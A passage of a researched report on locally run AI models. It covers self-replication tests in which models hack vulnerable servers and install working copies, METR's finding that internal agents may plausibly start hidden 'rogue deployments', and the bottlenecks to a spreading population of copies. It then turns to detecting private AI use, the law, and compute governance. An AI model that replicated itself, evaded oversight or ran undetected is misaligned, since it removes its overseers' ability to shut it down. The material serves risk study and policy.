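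AISI judged in December 2025 that models were unlikely to succeed at replicating themselves under real conditions, and it had seen none try spontaneously. The tasks in the RepliBench benchmark are simplified, while a model replicating itself in the real world would have to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. Even a perfect RepliBench score would not prove that a model could replicate itself or would ever try to. *SOCK* (2025), another benchmark, found that both open-weight and closed models faced serious obstacles, such as losing track of earlier information.

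In May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues combined these steps in a more realistic test, described in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). They told models to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a complete working model to it and start the copy. The table shows how often the new copy worked, excluding runs in which the model refused.

| Model | Access | Success rate |
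|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | open weights | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | open weights | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | open weights | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | open weights | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | closed | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | closed | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | closed | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | closed | 81% |

The closed models couldn't copy their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one machine to three others, on three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers gave it one instruction at the start and didn't intervene again.

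Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's success rate fell along the chain, from 19% of attempts at the first step to 9% at the second and 6% at the third. With only one attempt at each step, it would complete all three about once in a thousand tries.

The researchers also made the task much easier than a real attack. Each server had one simple flaw and no defences, and the researchers told the model which server to attack. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines would probably be the main bottleneck, because few servers on the internet have both a weakness and enough graphics memory.

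The paper also describes the smaller Qwen models as within reach of consumer hardware, but the tests ran them on a data-centre card with 80 GB of memory. Qwen3.6-27B fits on a gaming card only when compressed, and the paper does not test whether a compressed model does as well. Progress since May may matter more, because if the usual lag applies to this skill, models that fit on a gaming card are now at roughly the level where Claude's success rate jumped from 16% to 81%.

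There is less evidence about motives. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which over half of the tested models tried to replicate when researchers put them under pressure and gave them access to a group of machines. In 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people knowing. Such a group would start on the company's own machines, which the company could switch off once it found out.

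### Why nobody could recall the copies

In the Palisade Research experiment (Air et al.), each working copy had the full weights and could run without contacting the machine it came from, so shutting down the original would leave the copies running. Authorities could ask cloud companies to cut off copies on rented servers. For copies on private machines, they would have to find each owner, who might not know the model was there, and persuade them to shut it down.

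Authorities also couldn't be sure they had found every copy. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) calls verifiable deletion of model weights an unsolved problem, because anyone can copy the file. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strong restrictions on AI development, but the point about deletion doesn't depend on that view. Barnett also notes that not all systems that can replicate would be dangerous. Some might spread widely without being able to do much damage.

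METR studied this scenario in 2024 under the name "rogue replication". According to PulseAugur's summary of that work, *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR thought authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden groups of AI agents. METR still gave a specific test for replication lower priority than tests of general autonomy and the ability to adapt. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI once treated replication as a reason for stronger safeguards, but both have since downgraded it.

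### What would limit their spread

A population of copies grows only if each one makes more than one new copy, on average, before someone removes it. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder, and their models took 30 to 60 minutes to copy themselves. If every attempt took that long, a copy would have time for 240 to 480 attempts in ten days, and the population would grow if more than about one in 240 to 480 succeeded. This calculation leaves out the time needed to find targets. A copy that found only two suitable machines in ten days would need to succeed more than half the time.

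Most private computers don't have enough memory to run even a compressed model the size of Qwen3.6-27B. To spread to home computers, a frontier system would have to install a smaller model in its place, one without most of its abilities.

Private machines are also slow and unreliable hosts. A home computer can run only a few agents at once at a useful speed, and its owner may notice that games run slowly or that the fan never stops. People also switch their computers off, reinstall the software or sell the machine. The model would have to keep running despite all this for months, and staying in place was one of the skills on which the models AISI tested did worst. Its weights would also stay the same while defenders moved on to better models.

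Renting machines would avoid some of these problems, but Air and colleagues put the price of the card that ran the smaller Qwen models at $1 to $2 an hour, so each copy would need to earn $24 to $48 a day. Earning that honestly would be difficult, because anyone can run the same free model in an efficient data centre and charge less. Fraud might pay better, but it would give banks and police a reason to look for the system.

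These limits make a large, lasting population of self-copying programs on home computers unlikely with today's models. They matter less when a person releases such a program on purpose, because that person can pay for the first machines, choose the targets and repair whatever breaks.

### RAND's study of last resorts

If such a system did spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe, governments would have few good ways to stop it. Vermeer's RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) examined three extreme measures that a country might in principle take quickly and by itself.

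One way to disable AI systems is to explode a nuclear weapon high above the Earth, creating an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics over a wide area. According to 112.ua, the United States caused a powerful pulse in 1962 by setting off a hydrogen bomb 250 miles above the Pacific. A pulse strong enough to disable AI systems would also hit power grids and hospitals, and another nuclear state might mistake the explosion for an attack. Barnett adds that some data centres have shielding and could survive.

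Another option is to shut down the global internet, for example by interfering with the protocols that connect its separate networks. This may be practically impossible because the internet has so many cables and alternative routes, and it would cause enormous economic damage. A shutdown would stop a model from spreading to new machines, but copies already on private computers could keep running and start spreading again when the connection returned.

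The third is to send specialised AI systems to fight the rogue one. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), Vermeer found that none of the three is reliable and that all carry great uncertainty and a risk of severe side effects. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

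The downsides of these measures are so severe that they only make sense against a threat to whole societies, and no test has shown that a model on consumer hardware poses such a threat. The study is relevant to private machines mainly because it shows how few options remain once nobody can list where the copies are.

### Harms that need scale and harms that don't

Puri distinguishes harms that get worse roughly in proportion to the computing power behind them, such as mass surveillance and swarms of automated drones, from harms that need only a few successful outputs, such as the design of a deadly pathogen. The table sorts the main cases by whether one well-equipped home machine has enough computing power for them.

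| Harm | Is one machine enough? | What else limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse imagery and fake nudes | Yes | Very little |
| Fraud against chosen victims | Yes | Accounts, and a way to collect the money |
| A political bot campaign | Yes | Accounts that platforms don't remove |
| Advice on biological weapons | Yes, if the model knows enough | Laboratory, materials and practical skill |
| A break-in at one poorly defended organisation | Probably | The quality of the model and the defences |
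| Simultaneous attacks on thousands of organisations | No | Defenders, who can share what they learn |
| Surveillance of a whole population | No | Access to the data |
| A lasting population of AI agents | Only to start it | Suitable machines to spread to |

The break-in is a borderline case. In one set of cyber tests, AISI allowed models 2.5 million tokens per attempt, which an M5 Max running Qwen4-35B-A3B could generate in a little over four hours. A patient attacker could therefore make several attempts a day against one target, but working through thousands of targets at that rate would take years.

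Mass surveillance would need much more hardware. An M5 Max laptop running Qwen4-35B-A3B around the clock can read about 270 million tokens a day. A government that wanted to read 10,000 tokens a day from each of 50 million people would need about 1,800 of these laptops. It could buy that many, but using a data centre would be easier.

A harm that needs only one machine can become a large problem if enough people cause it. DeepNude was downloaded 95,000 times in a week, and running it didn't require a powerful computer. The total damage from such harms depends mostly on how many people want to cause them and how easily they can get the model.

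## Can anyone tell that a model is running in a private building?

Nobody outside a house can tell that a desktop computer inside is running an AI model. The computer uses no more electricity than many household appliances, and a local model doesn't need to send anything over the internet. Bigger installations become noticeable to the electricity company and, as they grow, to satellites.

### Power use, from one desktop to a data centre

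By Apple's measurements, four linked Mac Studios would draw at most about 1.2 kilowatts, about as much as a space heater. An average American home uses around 900 kilowatt-hours of electricity per month, an average of about 1.2 kilowatts. Running all four machines at full power around the clock would therefore double the household's consumption. The owner would notice the higher bill, but a neighbour's electric car might add nearly as much to theirs.

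*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small an AI facility must be to escape each method of detection. It covers data-centre chips, not gaming cards, and assumes roughly one kilowatt per H100. The table combines its results with Apple's measurements and Epoch AI's figures for the largest sites (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026).

| Installation | Power | What an outsider could notice |
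|---|---|---|
| One Mac Studio | 0.3 kW | Nothing unusual |
| Four Mac Studios | 1.2 kW | Higher electricity use, within the normal range for a home |
| 16 H100s | about 16 kW | Extreme use for a home, ordinary for a business |
| 100 H100s | about 100 kW | Common air-conditioning units |
| 1,000 H100s | about 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 10,000 H100s | about 10 MW | Cooling towers that show up in satellite images |
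| Colossus 2 (xAI) | 946 MW | More power than the city of San Diego uses on average |
| New Carlisle (Amazon and Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | The same, and the largest site Epoch AI tracks |

A load of roughly 10 kilowatts or more stands out from ordinary household use. Charging an electric car can take that much, but only for a few hours. A home that drew 10 kilowatts constantly would use 7,300 kWh per month, eight times the average. Running 16 H100s would use thirteen times the average. One of the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten review would require monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100s. An electricity company could probably pick out a cluster of that size in a house, but not in a commercial district. Even 100 kilowatts is normal for a business with large refrigerators or equipment that runs all night, and the United States has millions of commercial customers of about that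 size.

Satellite images begin to reveal data centres at about 10 megawatts. A facility of that size may cover only 2,000 square metres, but it sheds its heat through cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one next to such a small building stands out. Below 5 to 10 megawatts, cooling towers aren't worth the cost, and operators use the same cooling equipment as supermarkets and offices. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program by Joshua Clymer that searches satellite images for data centres. It found every facility above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which was 3.2 megawatts.

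The 10-megawatt figure comes from that one analysis and assumes that nobody is trying to hide the facility. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But finding a data centre doesn't reveal what it computes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) says that AI data centres are unlikely to be distinguishable from others by satellite and may be mistaken for industrial buildings. Infrared images could help, because a busy data centre stays at nearly the same temperature all day.

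Epoch AI combines satellite images with building permits, company announcements and news reports. It sometimes has to estimate a site's power from the visible cooling equipment, and thinks about 80% of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It mostly looks for sites that will reach about 100 megawatts or more, because smaller ones are harder to find.

### Heat, noise and internet traffic

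Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. A Mac Studio at its peak warms a room about as much as three people sitting in it. Sixteen H100s would give off as much heat as at least ten space heaters, so a house running them would need cooling even in winter. A thermal camera in the street could probably detect something unusual from that much heat.

A desktop running a model is about as loud as one running a game, but H100 servers have fans designed for rooms where nobody sits, so neighbours in a terraced house might well hear them. Authorities can also use instruments to measure sound and vibration, but only near the building. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore consider these instruments useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching a city.

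Internet traffic reveals little about a model running offline. Even a large training cluster may send little data over the internet, since its chips communicate over an internal network. An internet provider might notice decentralized training, because its participants exchange large updates at regular intervals. But backups and live video also involve heavy uploads, and encryption normally keeps the provider from reading what a customer sends.

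### Purchase and download records

A shop that sells an RTX 5090 has no reason to think the buyer wants it for AI, since the card is sold mainly to gamers. But sixteen H100s cost several hundred thousand dollars and have few uses in a home, so a sale to a private person would stand out.

Records of data-centre chips are fairly good but incomplete. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It has identified the buildings for only 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large sites. Chip registries could fill some of these gaps. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) adds that inspectors could ask suppliers of other specialised data-centre equipment about their customers. These methods don't cover computers bought from an electronics shop.

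Download records cover home users, but a list of everyone who downloaded a popular model would consist almost entirely of people doing nothing wrong. It would also leave out anyone who got a copy from a friend.

### Servers that their owners left open

Outsiders can identify some local models with near certainty because their owners have made them reachable from the internet. Many people run models with Ollama, a free program that by default accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Some owners change this setting, for instance to use the model from another device, and leave the server open to everyone. Security companies scan the internet for such servers, which reply with a list of their models.

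The largest published scan is the one by SentinelOne and Censys that also found models with their safeguards removed. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, the full account of the scan, counts 175,108 different Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days. Most came and went, and the scanners saw 36% only once. A core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. The total may count some computers several times, because home internet connections often change address.

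Other counts are much lower. Cisco's security group Talos found 1,139 open servers in September 2025 using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, from the newsletter insecurestack, repeated the search in April 2026 and found more than 25,000, including about 7,600 in the European Union. Some of the 22-fold increase is due to Shodan becoming better at recognising Ollama. Censys' *Ollama Drama* reports 10,600 servers identified with high confidence. More than a quarter of the servers it found weren't on Ollama's usual network port, so a simpler scan would have missed them. The April count is close to the core of 23,000, so a figure in the low tens of thousands at any one time seems plausible.

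Many of these machines are outside homes. SentinelLABS attributes 32% to the largest cloud companies and another 32% to telecom and residential networks. By a different classification, 56% are on fixed-line networks, which include home internet providers. The home machines tended to hold more models but ran them less of the time. The scanners couldn't classify 16% or 19% of the machines, depending on the method. Even for the rest, a network address usually identifies only the internet provider, and an investigator would have to ask the provider for the customer's name.

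These scans are the best direct evidence that people run models outside the big platforms, but nobody can work out the total number of home users from the number who left a server open.

### Cannabis farms and cryptocurrency mines

Police have long found indoor cannabis farms by the electricity their powerful lamps use and the heat they give off. The best-documented programme was in Sacramento, California, where the public electricity company searched its customers' data for the police for more than a decade. In 2014 it treated use above 7,000 kWh per month as suspicious, according to Privacy Guides' *California Court Ends Smart Meter Dragnet Surveillance Program* (2025), and it later lowered the threshold. The 2014 threshold equals a constant load of 9.6 kilowatts, or 32 Mac Studios running at peak power day and night.

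Cryptocurrency mines, which are buildings full of computers that earn digital money by doing calculations around the clock, use far more electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. The average site has 75 megawatts, enough to power 250,000 Mac Studios, and the largest have up to 500 megawatts.

Police in the English West Midlands also found a smaller mine by accident in May 2021. They raided an industrial unit that they believed was a cannabis farm, partly because a police drone had detected its heat, and found about 100 computers mining Bitcoin on stolen electricity. Mining machines commonly draw one to three kilowatts each, so the load was probably 100 to 300 kilowatts. The heat did indicate heavy power use, but the police were wrong about what the power was for.

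A single AI machine differs from both mainly because its owner doesn't need much power. Growers and miners earn more when they install more lamps or computers, and miners lose money whenever their machines stand idle. Someone who wants a model to write fraudulent emails may need it for only an afternoon. On a 100-watt laptop, even a full-length attempt at one of AISI's cyber tests would use only about 0.4 kWh, less than a typical tumble dryer uses for one load.

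Grow lights also tend to follow a daily schedule, while a computer's power use varies with what its owner is doing. A home AI user can easily afford the electricity, so the power company has no theft to investigate.

### What the law lets authorities look at

American courts protect the inside of the home especially strongly. In 1992, federal agents suspected Danny Kyllo of growing cannabis in his Oregon home. At 3:20 one morning, they pointed a thermal camera at the home from a car across the street and saw that the garage roof and one wall were unusually warm. A judge issued a search warrant based on the images, informants' tips and electricity bills, and the agents found more than 100 plants.

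In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that using a thermal camera on a home was itself a search, so the agents should have had a warrant. The rule applies when the government uses a device "not in general public use" to learn details of a home that it could have learned only by going inside. The government objected that the camera detected only heat outside the walls and revealed nothing intimate, but the court answered that inside a home "all details are intimate details".

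Anyone can now buy a thermal camera that plugs into a phone, so a future court might decide that such cameras are in general public use and that the rule no longer covers them. The rule is also about homes, and *Kyllo* left in place an earlier Supreme Court decision that allowed the government to take detailed aerial photographs of a chemical plant. Inspectors therefore have more freedom to examine a warehouse, where a large cluster is more likely to be.

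Electricity data raised the same issue in Naperville, Illinois, where the city installed smart meters that residents couldn't refuse. The meters recorded each home's consumption every 15 minutes, and the city kept the data for up to three years. Different appliances use power in different patterns, so such data can show when people sleep and which devices they own. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit ruled that collecting the data was a search, but a reasonable one that needed no warrant. The city wanted the data to run its electricity grid and had promised not to give it to the police without a warrant or court order. The judges warned that they might decide differently if a city took readings more often or gave the police easier access.

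That describes the Sacramento programme fairly well. The company searched the records of all 650,000 customers several times a year and gave the police more than 33,000 tips. In November 2025, a California court ruled that this broke a state privacy law. The law allows disclosure for an ongoing investigation, but the court found that searching everyone's records for signs of a possible crime didn't qualify. The court dismissed a separate claim under California's constitution, according to the digital-rights group EFF, whose lawyers helped bring the case. The ruling therefore rests on a state privacy law, and other states may not have a similar one.

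In the newest ruling, *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026), the Supreme Court decided that police conduct a search when they obtain a phone's location history from a company, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026). The police had used a "geofence" warrant, which covers data on every phone that was in a certain area. The court left a lower court to decide whether that warrant was reasonable. EFF stresses that the court regarded records made by phone apps as the user's own, even though a company stores them. Asking a website for records of everyone who downloaded a certain model would resemble a geofence warrant, but the court hasn't said whether the same protection covers downloads or purchases.

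The Netherlands gives people more say over their meters than Naperville did. Customers can object to having their meter read remotely under the Dutch grid operators' code of conduct, Netbeheer Nederland's *Gedragscode Slim Netbeheer*. The operators request voltage readings from a home only when there is a fault or they suspect one, according to Netbeheer Nederland's *Goedgekeurde use cases* (2025).

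Dutch police use heat measurements to look for cannabis. The government told the Dutch parliament, the Tweede Kamer, in the 2014–15 session that a heat measurement was only one of several indicators. It accepted that raiding a home intrudes on the residents' private life, especially when police find no cannabis, and said that recording mistaken raids would help improve police practice.

In both countries, police who have enough evidence of a crime can get permission to search a home and seize its computers. But running an open-weight model is legal, so even proof that someone is doing it would not normally justify a search.

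### Machines that an employer manages

Employers can see much more on the computers they own. Companies commonly install management software that lists the programs on each machine, and security software that records which ones run and what they connect to. An administrator could find a program such as Ollama, a 20 GB model file, or a graphics processor that is busy all night. The company can also stop staff from installing software and search its own network for open model servers.

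An employer who can see that a model is running still doesn't know what it is doing. To find out, the employer would have to read saved chats or record the screen, which many countries' laws restrict. These methods also don't cover an employee's private laptop. A government could ask a company or a university what runs on its machines and expect a fairly complete answer, but no organization could answer that question for a million households.

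### False alarms

Any search based on electricity use will catch many innocent people. Ban the Cams' *Judge rules police can't use electricity data to hunt pot grows* (2025) recounts that one of the people who sued in Sacramento had drawn police attention because medical equipment drove up their electricity use. The electricity company's analysts admitted that air conditioning, a heat pump or a large house could explain high use. Text messages from company officials mentioned that some of the households were Asian, which suggested racial profiling.

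The problem would be worse for AI because harmful use is rare. Suppose 100 of Sacramento's 650,000 customers were using a home computer for serious AI-assisted crime, and a test of the electricity data flagged 90% of them and 5% of everyone else. The test would flag 90 criminals and about 32,500 innocent households, so only about one in 360 flagged households would be a correct match.

No real test would come close to that accuracy. A gaming card draws a lot of power when it runs a model, but also when it runs a new game or renders a video, and a meter that takes a reading every 15 minutes can hardly distinguish these uses. A better meter might, but writing a fraudulent email uses electricity in the same way as writing an honest one, so the meter would flag everyone who uses a local model, including programmers and people who don't want to send their medical records to a company.

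### How private misuse comes to light

Investigators usually find harmful use through its effects. A bank notices a strange transfer, or a company discovers an intruder in its network. The Internet Watch Foundation finds AI-made abuse imagery on forums and websites, after offenders have shared it. Even in Kyllo's case, the agents suspected him before they used the camera.

The same is true of less serious offences. Moody (2026) points out in *How The Spread Of Local AI Models Makes Copyright Enforcement Harder* that European copyright law relies on a few large platforms to police what people share, while people who run models at home don't share their data with AI companies. A rights holder can't find out about an infringing picture until its maker publishes it.

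Investigators often can't tell from what a person has done whether they used a model, or which one. A fraudulent email looks the same whether a person, a model on a laptop or a model in a data centre wrote it. Investigators can still trace the email through the account that sent it and the account that received the money, and then seize the suspect's computer. But they can do this only after something has left the machine. If a person uses a local model to plan an attack and tells nobody, the first visible sign may be a purchase of materials or the attack itself.

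## What can rules on chips and computing power catch?

Governments that cannot see what a home computer is doing can still try to control the chips and computing power that AI needs. This approach, called compute governance, works well for large training runs and data centres. It works less well for a small private cluster and hardly at all for a single home machine, and its best-known supporters never meant it to cover such small systems.

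### Four properties of computing power

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the most detailed case for compute governance in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The 19 authors worked at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities and research centres. Anyone can copy the other things AI developers need, published data and algorithms, at almost no cost. A chip is a physical object, and while one person uses its computing power, nobody else can. Sastry and colleagues argue that computing power is also detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that its supply chain is concentrated. This description fits data centres very well but gaming cards only partly.

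Large-scale computing is detectable because it takes so much power and space. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and its owner needs a large building, permits and a grid connection. A single gaming card needs none of these, so it goes unnoticed.

Computing power is excludable because whoever holds the chips can stop others from using them. Most AI developers rent their chips, so a cloud company can cut them off. People who run AI at home have their own graphics cards, so a government can stop them only by taking the cards away.

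Officials can measure computing power by counting chips and looking up their speed. They can do this for a gaming card too, but the result is of little use for judging danger. A laptop with an M5 Max chip that ran Qwen4-35B-A3B nonstop for a year would perform about 4×10^19 FLOP. At that rate it would need about 260,000 years to reach 10^25 FLOP, the lowest general threshold in current law. A limit low enough to cover the laptop would also cover people who play video games.

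Gaming cards resemble data-centre chips most closely in their supply chain. Sastry and colleagues report that the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020, and that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print them. Nvidia designs over 90% of the graphics processors in data centres. It also designs the RTX 5090 gaming card, which TSMC makes. A government could therefore impose a rule on gaming cards at the factory. After that, the cards pass through thousands of shops and then a second-hand market, while data-centre chips mostly go to a few large buyers.

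### What its supporters concede

Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding consumer hardware from compute governance. By "AI chips" they mean only high-end data-centre chips, which they estimate made up less than 1% of advanced chips in 2022 and fewer than one in 400,000 chips of all kinds. People now use computers for nearly everything, so monitoring ordinary machines would expose their private lives. It would also give governments great power that they could abuse.

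Sastry and colleagues argue for regulating training partly because private use is hard to find. One copy of a model needs so little computing power that authorities would find it extremely hard to tell which computers are running it. The researchers conclude that rules on use alone can't prevent the worst harms and that governments also need to oversee development, while a model is still in a place they can find.

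They concede that algorithmic progress and better chips make compute governance harder over time, because abilities that once required a data centre eventually fall outside the rules. Regulators can still use it to track the most capable models, so it works better for risks that come from a model being at the frontier than for risks that arise once a model reaches a fixed level of ability.

Some specialised models need little computing power. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10^23 FLOP to train, about a hundredth as much as GPT-4. Sastry and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one graphics processor and $200. They write that compute governance can't reliably reach hardware of this size and that governments will need other policies.

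### The thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. It requires developers to publish information about their models' safety and report critical incidents, and places more duties on companies with over $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also uses 10^26 FLOP.

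President Biden set the first American threshold in a 2023 executive order. It required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It also required owners to report clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, which takes about 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Models small enough for a gaming card usually fall below all the general thresholds. At the now-common ratio of about 400 training tokens per parameter, a model the size of Qwen 3.8 would need about 11 trillion tokens and 1.7×10^24 FLOP, around a sixth of the EU threshold. Some much larger models also fall below it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4×10^24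 FLOP, less than half the EU threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a proposal to raise that threshold to 10^26, which would leave out still more open models.

When a model does cross a threshold, the duties fall on its developer. They depend on the amount of training, which is fixed before anyone downloads the weights, and later private use doesn't add to it. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. If the training estimate above is about right, Nous Research's fine-tuning of Qwen 3.8 would have had to be roughly 70,000 times larger to reach that level. The AI Act's rules for users also exempt people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes.

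Even for developers, the thresholds depend on honest reporting. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that none of the EU, the United States and Britain has set up an independent technical way to check the figures companies report.

### Chip registries

A registry would help with that check by recording who has the chips. In the version Sastry and colleagues describe, manufacturers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer of a data-centre chip, and each chip would carry an identifier that is hard to remove. Unregistered chips of similar quality would be hard to make because advanced chip factories are few and expensive.

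Such a registry would be good at showing that a company had quietly collected 10,000 chips, and it might show that a private buyer had collected 20. It would not show what either did with the chips.

Extending the registry to gaming cards would produce a huge list of people who mostly play games. Second-hand sales would soon make the list inaccurate, and it would still miss Macs, which people buy for every kind of work. Sastry and colleagues want governments to work out, before they set up a registry, how far it could exempt small consumers.

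### Chips that report where they are

A registry records where a chip went when it was last sold, and location checks would show whether it is still there. The US Chip Security Act would require these checks for exported advanced chips, mainly to stop smuggling to China.

As of December 9, 2026, the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law but not yet in force. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025. It passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee on March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports. In December, congressional leaders added it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. They released the negotiated text on December 8, but both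 chambers still had to hold their final votes, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the measures within days.

The version the committee passed gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose the method. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that on-site inspections are only one option and that the text calls for "periodic" ones. An owner who knows when the inspectors will come can return the chips before they arrive. Rehman has no legal training, but the bill's wording supports the point.

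A trusted server can also check a chip's location by "pinging" it, which means sending it a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Several servers together can narrow down the location enough to show that a chip meant for Malaysia is not there, but not nearly enough to identify a house.

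The chip industry has said different things in public and in private about whether chip tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Nvidia representatives told Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who co-sponsors the bill, that the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

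The Act would not cover a private machine in the United States, because its requirement applies only to exported chips. It also would not let anyone switch off a chip that turns up in the wrong place. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

### Chips that count their own work

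More ambitious proposals would have a chip measure how much computation it performs. H100s already contain counters that track their operations, and regulators could use these to monitor companies that cooperate. But owners can access the counters through the chip's built-in software, so the counters offer little protection against an owner who wants to cheat. One alternative would put thousands of tiny security circuits on each chip. They would hold an allowance that falls with every computation, and the chip would stop working when the allowance ran out unless its owner obtained a new licence.

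*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 such mechanisms by how close they are to being usable. It finds that the ones a treaty would need most, including reliable counters on the chip, are the least developed. It cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, with another four years before enough chips have the feature. If work began now, enough chips would have it between 2032 and 2034. Every gaming card and laptop in use today would still lack the counter, and many would still run models.

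Sastry and colleagues discuss a narrower idea that would spare home users by design. Manufacturers could limit how fast a chip exchanges data with chips outside an approved group, which would make it hard to build a large training cluster out of many small purchases. Gamers and people running a model on one card would notice nothing, because they don't need hundreds of linked cards.

### Identity checks by cloud companies

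Most AI developers rent their computing power, so cloud companies are well placed to check developers' identities. Biden's order would have made American providers verify the identity of foreign customers, including those who rented enough computing power to train a very large model. Sastry and colleagues calculated that this much would cost at least $100 million, so the requirement for large training runs would not have affected hobbyists or university laboratories.

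Providers' billing records already contain most of the necessary information, such as the type of chip, the hours used and how the chips are connected. Software using data like these has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy in tests across ten kinds of model, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who try to disguise their work. Customers can also evade it by splitting a job among several providers.

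American export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips but not remote access to them, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), by the Indian news agency IANS. Two members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, introduced the Cloud Security Act in June 2026 to address this gap. The bill would let cloud companies report suspicious use by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, but would not require them to.

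These checks do reach people who rent a server to run the largest open-weight models, which don't fit on their own machines. A strict identity rule might push some of them to run smaller models at home, where no such check applies.

### Export controls and gaming cards

The United States also decides which foreign buyers can get advanced chips. Its rules are based on the same performance rating that researchers use to calculate H100-equivalents. In October 2023 they set a limit of 4,800, about 30% of an H100's rating, even for gaming cards. Nvidia's best gaming card at the time, the RTX 4090, was just above the limit, so the company made a slightly slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D.

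The two cards are nearly identical for someone who runs a model at home, because both have 24 GB of memory and a memory bandwidth of about 1,000 GB per second. The rule restricted how fast a chip can do arithmetic, which matters most for training.

Congress may soon go further with data-centre chips. The AI Overwatch Act, another part of the defence bill, would stop Nvidia from selling its Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The government currently allows exports of the older H200 to China case by case.

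Export controls can slow down a country's large AI projects. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that they rest on assumptions nobody can yet verify, for instance that officials will notice chips passing through a third country and that buyers can't make up for a ban by combining many weaker chips. The controls also don't restrict domestic buyers. Their largest effect on home users everywhere may be indirect. Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models, so if a chip shortage slowed those companies down, people would have fewer models to download.

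### An earlier attempt to restrict gaming cards

Nvidia once tried to deter people from using its gaming cards for something other than games. In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying so many cards that gamers struggled to find any. Nvidia added a limiter that roughly halved the speed at which new cards could mine Ethereum, then the most popular currency to mine with graphics cards. The limiter did not last beyond 2022.

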